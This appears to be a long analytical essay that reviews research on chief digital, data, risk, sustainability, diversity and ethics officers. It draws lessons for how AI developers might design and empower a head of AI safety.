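Measured tenure also depends on who is surveyed. In *Chief marketing officer role design*, Whitler, Rego and Morgan (2025) surveyed 195 heads of marketing twice, a year apart, and more than half had been in the job for at least six years. The method favours people who stay, since anyone who left between the surveys dropped out of the sample. Even so, the result suggests that 27.5 months is a poor guide to marketing chiefs in general. An average can also combine two quite different groups. Among the 22 information chiefs in Denford and Dacin's pilot, average tenure was four years, but half lasted two years or less and four lasted more than ten.

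IMD argues that digital chiefs have short tenures because companies set them up to fail. In its account, a new officer arrives with a broad mandate and impresses everyone with presentations about disruption. She then tries to consolidate projects that belong to other managers, who see this as meddling and stop returning her calls. Her team shrinks, rival projects start up without her, and she leaves. One digital chief told IMD that successful general managers spend their own investment money and cannot be forced to use a central digital team. This account relies heavily on digital chiefs, who have an interest in blaming the design of the job. Still, the same could plausibly happen to a head of AI safety who has a company-wide mandate while the research and product chiefs control the staff and computing power.

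A high turnover of people is not the same as a failing post. Companies replace their marketing chiefs often and then appoint new ones.

### Why some posts last

Legal backing helps explain why the chief financial officer's post is secure. Since 2002, American law has required the finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports along with the chief executive. But the law did not create the post, since IBM already had a finance chief reporting directly to Gerstner in 1994. The chief information officer has lasted without a comparable legal duty. A law can probably protect a post that companies already find useful, but advocates of mandatory AI officers might hope for it to do more than that.

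Control of a budget is harder to assess, because the case for it is sensible but mostly anecdotal. O'Reilly includes funding and decision rights among the things a company should settle before it appoints a digital chief, and the general managers who ignored their digital chief had their own budgets. Whitler and colleagues include resources in their theory of the marketing chief's role but did not test that part.

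Having a measurable task may matter more to whether a post survives. Guadalupe and colleagues point out that a profit-and-loss statement has the same format in every division, so a finance chief can add the divisions up. Chief digital officers often started with vague job descriptions and measures of success. AI risk is closer to the digital case, because the results of a test of whether a model helps with malware can't be added to those of a test for bias in hiring. Marketing is a partial counterexample, since its results are also hard to measure and the post has survived.

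The best evidence on how well a job fits its holder also comes from marketing. Whitler and colleagues call 54% of the roles in their sample misaligned, based on how broad the duties were, whether the holder had previously run a business with its own profit and loss or had worked mainly in support roles, and the post's status relative to other executives. They expected broad duties to suit people who had run a business and narrow duties to suit career specialists. By that standard, 45% of the roles were a poor match before they took status into account. They did not measure whether marketing chiefs had more duties than authority.

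The marketing chiefs also rated their companies' performance against competitors, and Whitler and colleagues converted the ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The differences were small. Companies where a former business manager had broad duties averaged 60.9, compared with 57.2 where the duties were narrow. For career specialists, the gap between a good match and a poor one was less than a point.

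A good match made much more difference in high-status posts, where well-matched roles scored about 62.5 and poorly matched ones about 55. Low-status posts scored between 55 and 57 whether or not the match was good. If something similar holds for AI, a developer gains little from giving a prominent, company-wide risk post to an excellent researcher who has never run anything across departments. The comparison is loose because the scores are self-reported and come from marketing, and a company that is doing well may give its marketing chief more status as a result.

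Companies may not notice such problems. Whitler and colleagues cite a McKinsey study in which 90% of chief executives thought their marketing chief's role was well defined, but only 22% of marketing chiefs agreed.

Some tasks come to an end, and this explanation fits the cases better than any of those above. A company closes its books every year, but it needs to "go digital" only once. PwC's consultants expected the chief digital officer to disappear because every executive would become responsible for digital work. Firk's results complicate this, since the need to push colleagues along faded while the need to coordinate them, which is ongoing, grew. But IMD asked in *Do companies still need a Chief Digital Officer?* (2024) whether existing executives could do the job.

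This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on four posts. It suggests that an executive hired to get a company using AI will eventually finish the job, whereas a developer's risk work starts again with every new model.

### Posts that promote AI and posts that restrain it

A count of AI executives can easily combine people with opposite jobs. Levi Strauss's chief strategy and artificial intelligence officer is employed to help the company use AI, while a lab's head of safety or a bank's chief risk officer is employed partly to stop or slow some uses of it. A company could therefore have many AI executives and nobody whose job is to object to a launch.

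The title of chief AI officer is now common enough for SHRM to include it in a glossary of C-suite posts. INSEAD Knowledge lists it among the newer arrivals, next to the chief metaverse officer. An order requires US federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, so the number of them in government doesn't measure demand in companies.

The chief data officer is a closely related post. PwC's *Want to boost growth?* reports that, among the world's 2,500 largest listed companies, the number with an executive-level data chief rose by 29% between 2021 and 2022, taking the share from about a fifth to just over a quarter. The figure comes from a consultancy that links the post to faster revenue growth, but a fast-growing company can also better afford another executive.

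Chief data officers and chief digital officers share the initials CDO. *The steady rise of the Chief Data Officer* notes that PwC had written about digital chiefs for ten years before it produced its first global study of data chiefs. Anyone who counted CDOs by their initials would have seen one long rise, even if companies were closing digital posts and opening data posts. Counts of AI executives could mislead in a similar way. If a company renames its data chief "chief AI officer" without changing anyone's work, the count still goes up by one.

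The counts of chief digital and data officers are therefore a fairly good guide to the future of executives who promote AI, but a rather poor one for those who restrain it. A company has reason to keep a promoter for as long as she improves sales or efficiency. An executive who delays launches visibly costs the company money, while the harm she prevents never appears in the accounts. Chief risk officers at banks are in a similar position, so they are a better comparison for executives who restrain AI.

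### When a title disappears

General Electric announced its first chief information officer, Gary Reiner, in 1996, and its annual filings listed the post among its corporate officers for the next ten years. In 2007 the post disappeared from the list, but Denford and Dacin found that Reiner still held it and that GE's website still called him a senior corporate officer. They suspect, perhaps rightly, that the post had lost status. A researcher who relied on the filings would have wrongly recorded that the post had ended.

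A count can also leave out posts that exist. The delivery company UPS created the post of chief information officer in 1985 but did not list one among its corporate officers until its filing for 2000, so a count based on filings would miss the first fifteen years.

Merged posts are harder still to classify. More than 28% of the chief digital officers whom Kunisch and his colleagues found also had another responsibility, such as marketing or technology, but they were counted like anyone else with the title. Because the count depends on titles, it falls by one if a company drops "digital" from an officer's title, even if she spends as much time on digital work as before, and it doesn't change if she keeps the title but stops doing the work.

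According to *The death of the CDO*, a trade article, UBS merged its digital post into a broader operations and technology role in 2023, after it took over Credit Suisse. That left at least one person answerable for digital work. Walmart went further in 2021 when the head of its US e-commerce business left. It appointed no successor, folded the division into its main operations and declared that digital was "everyone's job". A count of executive posts would fall by one in either case, whether or not anyone was still answerable for the work.

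## Studies of banks: chief risk officers and risk-taking

A bank's chief risk officer checks colleagues who earn bonuses by taking risks, much as a head of AI safety checks colleagues who want to launch. In both cases, outsiders bear part of any loss. Governments insure deposits and tend to rescue the largest banks, so depositors and other lenders have less reason to watch what a bank does with their money.

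Banks also leave much better records than AI developers. Large American banks report their loans and derivatives to the Federal Reserve every quarter. Publicly traded banks also disclose what their five best-paid executives earn, and their share prices show what investors think of their losses. Researchers have used these records to study whether risk officers reduce risk, but two of the main studies seem to contradict each other.

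### More risk officers, riskier derivatives

According to the University of Toronto's article, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin, who proposed the idea of organizational licensing discussed earlier, studied the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, which were privately traded options, swaps and credit derivatives. With these, the other party may fail to pay, or the bank may be unable to get out of the contract at the price it expected. Banks with a chief risk officer were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. This suggests that they weren't simply trading more of everything.

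JPMorgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002. Its holdings of credit derivatives nearly tripled within a year, and by 2008 they had grown more than twentyfold. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also saw large increases after making similar appointments. But holdings of these new derivatives soared across the industry, so the appointments may not have caused the increases.

One of the two causes the study proposes is the risk officers' agenda of maximising risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk officers shrank the financial cushions that protected banks because they thought "this margin for error didn't serve shareholders". Derivatives helped them take a bank right up to its limits. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of bank risk officers, describes a related ambition. Some risk departments wanted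 an expert voice in important decisions, while others wanted to merge risk management formally with performance management. An officer who wanted that merger could plausibly come to favour a risky product with good returns.

The other proposed cause is licensing, in which the managers of trading desks policed themselves less once somebody else was in charge of risk.

The data show which banks had a risk officer and what derivatives those banks held, so they do not test either cause directly. The kinds of derivatives the banks chose and the history of the profession give some indirect support to the agenda explanation. The licensing explanation is pure inference, because a bank's holdings cannot show whether a trading manager had stopped checking her own positions or the risk officer had encouraged her to take bigger ones. Dobbin and his co-authors write only that they "suggest" both causes.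 An earlier version of the work, *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin 2016), also gave a role to chief executives and fund managers.

The study is therefore good evidence that having a chief risk officer did not keep banks out of risky derivatives, but weak evidence that other managers became less careful. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis of 2007–08 but had much less trouble with derivatives, so the post alone did not cause the damage. Pernell wonders whether Canadian risk officers had a different agenda or whether chief executives and large investors restrained them.

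### Stronger risk management, smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each company every year on an index of the strength of its risk management, built from six items:

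- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent for the whole company
- whether she was an executive officer
- whether she was among the five best-paid executives
- her pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

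The researchers weighted the six items using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single score that best captures how the items vary together. They therefore did not have to decide which items mattered most. Four of the six items concern the risk officer, and three of those concern her rank or pay. In a working-paper version with the same title, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) described her relative pay as a key constituent of the index.

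Pay is a sensible measure of a risk officer's standing, but most of these pay figures are estimates. The risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the annual observations. In the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive. This probably makes some weak officers look stronger than they were, which should make any benefit of having a strong one harder to detect.

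They compared the index with "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in each year (about 13 days). The typical figure was 4.7%. They controlled for the bank's size, profitability, capital, bad loans and other characteristics. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index (a fairly large difference between banks) had tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower in the following year, which means an average loss of 4.4% or 4.1% on those days instead of 4.7%. The larger effect comes from comparing each bank with itself over time.

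This benefit is modest and depends on the statistical controls. Without them, the index and tail risk are almost unrelated, partly because the banks with strong risk management were also larger and in riskier businesses.

Banks with a high index in 2005 and 2006 also did better during the crisis in 2007 and 2008. They had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns, and their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of these effects, which come from comparing different banks that may also differ in unmeasured ways. They also cite a study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, which found fewer defaults where the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay.

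Tail risk is useful for judging the licensing theory because it measures the overall result, including the effect of any carelessness among traders because a strong risk officer was watching. If stronger risk management, as measured by the index, did cause the lower losses, it more than made up for any such carelessness.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines 372 American banks, many of them small. The average bank's shares lost 38% of their value between July 2007 and December 2008. About one bank in eight had a chief risk officer on its executive board, the top management team. Shares in those banks lost 38.5%, compared with 37.9% for the rest, and the study found no benefit from having the officer on the board after controlling for other differences between the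 banks.

Among 85 mostly larger banks, those whose risk officer reported to the board of directors had share returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks. Returns were about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who wants growth may neglect risk, so a risk officer who reports to the chief executive has trouble getting risk the attention it deserves.

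That explanation is plausible, but the gap is suspiciously large. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have produced much of the difference. The finding is a good reason to study reporting lines further, but it is too fragile a basis for deciding where an AI developer's risk officer should report.

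The results on risk committees are broadly similar. In the same 85 banks, having a dedicated risk committee was associated with share returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in a year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. By these estimates, a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average committee met about four times. Few of these banks had a committee, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but a board that sets up a committee and rarely convenes it may well have wanted it mainly for show.

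### The post or the power

| Study | What it measured about risk management | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pernell and colleagues | Whether the bank had a chief risk officer | Derivatives held | More of the riskiest kinds |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | The officer's presence, rank and pay, plus the board's risk committee | Share losses on the worst days | Smaller losses where the index was higher |
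| Aebi and colleagues | A seat on the executive board | Share returns in the crisis | No clear difference |
| Aebi and colleagues | Reporting line | Share returns in the crisis | Better if to the board, worse if to the chief executive |

Much of the difference between these results is probably because Pernell and her colleagues measured whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how powerful the position was. By 2006, 96% of the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer, so their scores just before the crisis depended almost entirely on the officer's rank and pay and on the board's risk committee. In the 2010 version of their paper, they left the officer's presence out of the index because banks did not report it reliably, and still found lower risk at banks with high scores.

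But the explanation doesn't fit some of the most prominent banks. Wells Fargo had the highest score of all 72 before the crisis, and JPMorgan had the fifth highest. Both are among the three banks that Pernell's study uses to show how derivatives grew after a risk officer arrived. Pernell also says that banks gave the new executives "a lot more power", and that this made matters worse because they used it to pursue profit. In Aebi's study, a seat on the executive board, which is also a sign of standing, made no visible difference.

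The studies probably disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Derivatives figures usually record the value of the underlying assets, so two contracts that cancel each other out both count in full. A bank can therefore hold many derivatives without losing more on its worst days. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks with an above-average risk management index held more than six times as many derivatives for trading, relative to their assets, as the other banks. The 2010 version of their paper reported that banks with stronger risk management traded fewer derivatives in the crisis, after adjusting for other differences. That result was no longer statistically significant in the final version, which adjusted more fully for size. Derivatives could have grown a lot under risk officers while the stronger officers kept losses somewhat lower.

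The evidence is also unclear about whose power matters. Ellul and Yerramilli split the index into the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight. In the 2010 version of their paper, lower risk during the crisis was associated with the officer's pay. In the final version, which measured risk somewhat differently, it was associated mainly with the board's oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither part alone was reliably linked to tail risk. Their work supports having both a senior, well-paid risk officer and an active board, but gives little basis for choosing between them.

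A bank scores higher on the index if its risk committee has a director with financial experience, but Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from finance did, if anything, worse in the crisis. People who understand complicated risks may be better at limiting them but also more confident about taking them.

JPMorgan's later history shows how much an index can miss. In 2012, the bank lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in its London investment office. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that the bank had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee at the time, and that the London office had its own risk officer. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, testified that the office had misinformed senior management, who had then misinformed the committee. The committee's three members were the president of a natural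 history museum, the head of a manufacturing and technology company, and the president of a family investment firm who had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. The third member would probably have given the bank the highest score for experience on Ellul and Yerramilli's index.

### Did risky banks hire risk officers?

Pernell's result could arise because a bank that plans to expand in credit derivatives has a good reason to hire a chief risk officer who understands them. Appointments of risk officers and the use of derivatives would then rise together even if the officers did nothing to encourage the growth or slowed it.

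Pernell's account partly answers this, because in it the pressure to appoint risk officers came from outside the banks. Dobbin names the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, as a source of that pressure. If banks appointed risk officers to satisfy the law, their trading plans mattered less to the decision.

The timing in Ellul and Yerramilli's data fits this poorly. In 2001, 82% of their banks already had a chief risk officer or an equivalent. Their index rose most in 2000, just after a 1999 law removed some restrictions on what banks could do. They count some chief credit officers as equivalents, which makes the post look older than a narrower definition would. Still, many banks may have strengthened their risk management because they were moving into riskier business.

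Ellul and Yerramilli's result could understate or overstate the benefit of strong risk departments. It would understate the benefit if risky banks are the ones that build strong departments, and overstate it if cautious banks both take fewer risks and pay their risk officers well, because some of the apparent benefit would then come from caution the banks already had.

If banks respond to danger by strengthening their risk management, those that did worst during Russia's 1998 financial crisis should have improved the most afterwards. They did not improve any faster than other banks, and their risk management was weaker in the following years. This suggests that a bank's culture tends to persist, which would make the benefit of a risk officer look larger than it is.

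Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a culture that never changes, but not the effect of a new chief executive who cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used the amount by which other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000 to predict each bank's own risk management index in later years. The benefit remained. But this method works only if the other banks' changes had no connection with the bank's later losses except through its own risk management, which may not hold because banks of similar size often have similar businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that risk management reduces risk and that changing attitudes drive both risk management and risk, but they say the two explanations are difficult to tell apart.

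Aebi and colleagues' study is more exposed to this problem. They used information from 2006, so no bank in their data could have changed its reporting line in response to the crisis, but a cautious board may both want to hear from the risk officer directly and avoid bad loans. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* makes a cleaner comparison using the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the largest banks to have a chief risk officer whether or not they wanted one.

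On balance, the three studies point to a modest benefit from strong risk management as a whole, but none gives much reason to expect a benefit from having a chief risk officer alone.

### From banks to AI developers

The warning about the risk officer's agenda is the lesson from banks that applies best to AI developers, because it does not depend on anything specific to finance. Banks gave authority to people who judged their own success partly by profit. An AI developer creates a similar temptation if it ties its head of safety's bonus to launches or gives her targets for research progress. Her rank and pay would then be weak evidence of how she uses her authority.

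Licensing might also occur at AI developers, but even the bank study did not observe it. One precaution is for the chief executive to keep responsibility for risk, as Warren Buffett did at Berkshire Hathaway. In a letter quoted by Governance Intelligence, he told shareholders that "a CEO must not delegate risk control" and that any trouble would be his fault, not that of a risk committee or chief risk officer. An AI developer's chief executive could say the same about a launch, though it would mean more if the board were prepared to hold the executive to it.

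The evidence that strong risk management reduces losses is harder to apply to AI companies, because the losses in these studies fell on the banks' shareholders. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victims may be a hospital and its patients, and the developer may lose nothing. A risk officer who is good at protecting the company from losses might not do much to protect those victims. This problem may also exist in banking. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the very largest banks had higher tail risk than their other characteristics would predict, and they connect this with the expectation that the government would rescue these banks.

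A bank's risk officer can also argue in the same terms as the people she is checking. She can put a price on a portfolio's risk and compare it with the profit the portfolio brings in. Those prices can be badly wrong, as when banks relied on historical data and underestimated the risk of American mortgages, but they give her a way to challenge a trader. A head of AI safety may have only a test result whose meaning is disputed. She probably needs more formal authority than her counterpart at a bank, because she is less likely to win an argument with numbers.

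A chief risk officer at an AI developer may also get less support from investors than one at a bank. In Ellul and Yerramilli's study, banks with stronger risk management earned higher share returns only in the crisis years, when the dangers they had avoided became visible. If an AI developer avoids harming outsiders, its shareholders may never notice.

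## Studies of sustainability, diversity and ethics officers

A sustainability officer should protect people who live near the company's factories, and a diversity officer should help employees and applicants whom managers might otherwise pass over. Unlike a bank's risk officer, who mainly protects the bank, both may cost the company money for somebody else's benefit, as a head of AI safety does when she delays a launch. But their results are easier to check than hers, because large American employers must report the race and sex of their managers to the federal government, and many polluters must report their toxic emissions.

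### Better scores, dirtier factories

Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, studied S&P 500 companies between 2005 and 2014. They expected a chief sustainability officer to draw other executives' attention to social problems. They also expected the officer to do more to reduce bad conduct than to increase good conduct, because bad news attracts more attention.

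Chen gives the main figures in INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer*. The researchers used standardised scores for 442 companies, covering the environment, employee relations, diversity, products and the local community. Companies with a sustainability chief scored 1.342 units higher on responsible activities and 3.338 units lower on irresponsible ones. The reduction in irresponsible activities was larger in industries such as tobacco, and in companies whose board had a sustainability committee. (The two accounts disagree about whether a committee strengthened or weakened the effect on good works. They agree that it helped to reduce harm, which matters more for AI safety.)

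In *Do Chief Sustainability Officers Make Companies Greener*, Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi (2019) studied pollution by the S&P 500 companies that had to report toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency from 2006 to 2011. They found that companies with a chief sustainability officer polluted more than those without one, the opposite of what they had expected. Where environmental regulation was strict, however, companies with a chief sustainability officer had better environmental performance. Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi argue that enforcement makes it easier to monitor emissions and hold companies to account for them.

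The two studies cover overlapping years and many of the same kinds of company, so the choice of outcome measure probably explains much of the difference in their results. Pollution is only one part of Fu's scores, so a company can raise its total by treating its staff better while its factories emit as much as before.

That doesn't mean sustainability chiefs cause pollution, because companies with a problem may have had more reason to create the post, as with risky banks. Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi tried to correct for this by matching companies that had the post with similar companies that did not, but matching works only on characteristics researchers can measure. Liu (2025), in *When Should Sustainability Have A C‐Suite Seat*, found that both external and internal factors predicted which S&P 500 companies had the post, so they are not a random group. A conscientious officer might also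 count emissions more carefully, which would raise the reported figure without any extra pollution. Similarly, the number of recorded incidents could rise at an AI developer because a new head of safety starts to record incidents that nobody used to write down.

A company's record before the appointment seems to matter too. Peters, Romi and Sanchez (2019), in *The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance*, used ratings from the research firm KLD and concluded that the post of sustainability officer may be "more of a symbolic versus substantive governance mechanism". Companies that already had poor ratings did not improve after making the appointment, even when they hired an expert, and those that hired a non-expert got worse at first. Companies with better ratings improved significantly, but only after three years.

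This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a head of safety will reform a careless AI developer. The companies that most needed help got the least from the post, perhaps because an officer needs cooperative colleagues and working systems to achieve much. The three-year delay is also a problem because people tend to hold new executive posts only briefly, so a developer might replace its head of safety, or drop the post, before her work could show up in any rating.

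### Giving somebody responsibility for diversity

The best evidence that specialist staff can change a company's conduct comes from a study of who gets management jobs. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Dobbin later helped to link bank risk officers with risky derivatives, so he does not reliably favour specialist posts. The researchers asked personnel managers when their workplace had adopted any of seven diversity programmes, and compared the answers with the employers' annual reports to the government.

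Three of the programmes assigned responsibility for progress: full-time diversity staff, a committee with members from several departments, and an affirmative action plan, which contains annual targets and normally comes with an officer to pursue them. The other four tried to change individuals. Training and evaluations were meant to reduce managers' bias, while networking and mentoring gave women and minorities useful contacts.

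The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed while a programme was in place. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time and adjusted for changes in its size and workforce and in the economy. A dash means they found no statistically clear change.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
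| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |

Only the committees and full-time staff helped all three groups, and the gains were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that appointed diversity staff, white women's share of management jobs rose from 15.7% to 17.1%, and black men's from 2.1% to 2.4%. Most of these jobs were probably junior, because the federal category covers everyone above first-line supervisor.

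Line managers still had a large say in promotions after diversity staff arrived. As with the banks' share losses, the figures already include the effect of any managers who made less effort as a result, and all three groups still gained. The training, evaluation, networking and mentoring programmes also worked better for at least one group when somebody was responsible for diversity.

An employer that had already decided to change might have hired diversity staff and promoted more women in the same period. To check for this, Kalev and colleagues tested whether management was already changing two or three years before each programme began, and repeated the analysis using only employers that eventually adopted the programme. Neither test changed the results much. The results also held after the researchers removed workplaces with sudden jumps, which could have come from employers giving women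 and black employees a management title for the same work.

The success of the committees is more surprising, since each member of a committee can leave the work to the others. Kalev and colleagues suggest that these committees instead made people from different departments take responsibility for a shared goal. However, the committees monitored progress and proposed remedies over several years, and did not usually approve particular promotions. An AI developer might use a similar committee to find out why testers keep running out of time, but it could be a poor choice for deciding whether to launch a particular model.

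### Why universities saw no such gain

Bradley, Garven and colleagues (2018) found a much less favourable result in *The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring*. They studied 462 American universities from 2001 to 2016, during which the share with an executive-level chief diversity officer rose from 5% to 68%. Their main outcome was the share of new hires who were black, Hispanic, Native American or Pacific Islander. They found no significant effect on the hiring of administrators or of academics without tenure.

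In the analysis that tried to correct for universities' reasons for creating a diversity chief post, the share among academics hired with tenure was 5.6 percentage points lower when a university had one. That result deserves little weight because it disappeared when Bradley and colleagues measured each university's performance relative to others hiring in the same year.

Hatch-Tocaimaza (2018), in *Research Design Flaws Identified in Study*, reported that diversity experts questioned the study's motivation, analytic approach and interpretation of the results. The study's data also record hiring but not departures, so the main results would miss any benefit from a diversity officer persuading people to stay. By contrast, Kalev and colleagues measured everyone who held a management job, which captures hiring, promotion and retention together.

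Both studies could still be right, because a chief diversity officer at a university has less influence over the outcome. Individual departments choose most academics, and the officer cannot easily overrule them. The officer also depends on the supply of candidates. In 2016, members of the minority groups in the study earned 14% of the doctorates that American universities awarded to citizens and permanent residents, and 8% of those in the physical and earth sciences. A company, by contrast, can fill a junior management job by promoting an existing employee. Supply is not the whole explanation, though, since universities with a chief diversity officer did no better even when compared with other universities hiring that year.

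Whether somebody already had the task may matter more. Equal opportunity offices were common long before universities began to appoint diversity chiefs, so many of the new executives probably joined a university where somebody was already doing the work. Kalev's data offer weak evidence that this reduces the benefit of a new appointment. Federal contractors normally had an affirmative action officer, and at those employers full-time diversity staff raised the odds by about 8% for black women and about 10% for black men. At employers without a federal contract, the gains were about 23% and 27%.

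The university study could also have missed a modest benefit. In 2016, minority candidates made up 11.6% of new tenure-track academics. If a diversity chief increased the odds by as much as diversity staff did in Kalev's workplaces, that share would rise by about 1.5 percentage points. For academics hired with tenure, even an estimated difference of 2.8 points was only weakly significant, so the study could easily have missed a 1.5-point gain in that group.

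If the same reasoning applies to AI, a developer gains most when it makes someone responsible for safety for the first time. It gains less from appointing a chief over an existing safety team while research and product managers still make the decisions. A head of safety also faces a supply problem, because she can't choose a reliable malware filter if nobody has invented one. She may be able to argue for a delay, though, whereas a university can't leave all its teaching posts empty.

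By 2016, only one university in the sample had abolished its post, and its provost took over the duties. The journal version, *The impact of chief diversity officers on diverse faculty hiring* (Bradley, Garven and colleagues, 2022), extends the data to 2019, so neither version covers the period since 2023, when some American universities and companies closed diversity posts. A null result from creating a post is also weak evidence about the effect of removing one, because an officer who changed little at first may since have taken on work that nobody else knows how to do.

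### Programmes inside and outside ordinary work

Business ethics researchers have tested the idea of decoupling. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999), in *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance*, distinguished ethics programmes that companies integrate from those they can easily decouple from the rest of the organisation. At an AI developer, a yearly ethics course that staff click through would be easy to decouple. A rule that engineers cannot switch on a new model until the risk owner has answered the testers' objections would be much harder to ignore.

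Using surveys and company records, Weaver and colleagues found general support for the theory that outside pressure encourages the easily decoupled kind. Commitment from top managers could encourage both kinds. A companion study, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), similarly found that a company's environment had more influence on the scope of its ethics programme, while top managers' commitment had more influence on whether the programme relied on compliance or on shared values.

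Many ethics programmes of the time appear to have had little substance. According to Newswise's *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics*, the same three researchers surveyed America's largest industrial and service companies, received 254 responses, and found that most companies with formal programmes were only "going through the motions". Enron had an ethics code of more than 60 pages, but researchers quoted by Newswise found little evidence that it had affected executives' strategic decisions.

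These studies describe what the programmes contained and how companies used them, not how often employees broke the rules. ECI's *State of Ethics in Large Companies* comes closer to measuring conduct, reporting that very large companies with effective ethics programmes have half as many rule violations as those without. However, ECI promotes such programmes, and the comparison may be partly circular, because people are less likely to judge a programme effective if the company has many violations. The figure is a reason to want a good programme, but it is poor evidence that appointing an ethics officer will produce one.

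A more recent study suggests that executives can improve outcomes their job titles don't mention. Viets and von Delft (2025), in *Chief Digital Officer Presence and Corporate Environmental Performance*, examined 374 listed American companies from 2005 to 2021, a much longer period than Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi covered. They found that having a chief digital officer improved environmental performance, measured by greenhouse gas emissions, possibly because digital chiefs change how a company operates and less wasteful operations use less energy. If so, involvement in operations mattered more than a formal duty to protect the environment.

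That would be a useful lesson for AI developers, but it has limits. Saving energy also saves money, so a digital chief may never have to choose between the company and the climate. A head of safety likewise faces no conflict when she finds a cheaper way to run malware tests, but she does when the tests show that the company should postpone its most profitable launch of the year.

### Which outside pressure helps

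Weaver found that outside pressure encourages programmes that companies can easily decouple from their operations, which seems to conflict with the finding that sustainability chiefs get better results under strict regulation. The two findings are largely compatible if the pressure took different forms. A company can satisfy a demand for an ethics programme by creating one, but appointing a sustainability chief does not satisfy a limit on emissions, at least if an inspector checks them.

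Federal contractors in Kalev's data had to write affirmative action plans and assign responsibility for them, but winning a contract did not by itself increase diversity in management. Diversity did increase after enforcement. The odds of representation in management rose by about 8% for both white women and black men after a federal compliance review. After a discrimination lawsuit, they rose by about 15% for white women and by 3% to 5% for black women and black men.

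Outside scrutiny can also change a programme's results. At employers without federal contracts, the odds for white and black women fell by roughly 10% after diversity training. At federal contractors, the odds rose by about 11% for white women and 9% for black men. Kalev and colleagues think contractors did better because the rules encouraged them to put somebody in charge. Training may have seemed less optional when a manager had to account for the results.

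Investors, customers and suppliers can apply this pressure as well as regulators. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2021) used plant-level data and found that companies cut toxic releases and greenhouse gases after activist investors targeted them. Air quality improved within a mile of the plants. The companies had spent money on new pollution-control equipment, and the researchers ruled out lower production and biased reporting as explanations. The study of ethics codes that Newswise described also found that pressure worked far better when it came from groups that do business with a company, such as customers, suppliers and shareholders.

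The investor study raises the possibility that pressure on companies, rather than specialist posts, produces most of the change, which would weaken the case for those posts. A sustainability chief at a closely regulated company might only carry out changes that the regulator would have forced anyway. Even so, somebody has to choose the equipment and make sure the plant installs it. Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi's result is consistent with pressure and a specialist achieving more together than either would alone.

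A specialist seems able to help even when no regulator is watching her particular programme. Diversity staff did well at employers without federal contracts, and for black managers they did better there than at employers with them. Employers without contracts still faced some outside pressure, because other laws against discrimination applied to them.

AI developers can therefore learn from both the ethics codes and the emissions reports. Customers or investors who ask whether a developer has a head of safety will encourage it to appoint one. They would learn more by asking which launches changed after her team objected, and by making a contract depend on the answer. However, a customer may want an early launch as much as the developer does.

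### When sustainability posts close

Companies have recently begun to do without sustainability chiefs. *The 2026 Chief Sustainability Officer Report* (2026), by Weinreb Group, a firm that recruits them, counted 193 at listed American companies in July 2026, down from 216 eighteen months earlier. This was the first fall since the counts began in 2011. Sustainability chiefs were leaving at about the usual rate, but new appointees made up 24% of the total instead of the usual 62% or so. Companies seem to have left vacancies unfilled more often than they pushed people out.

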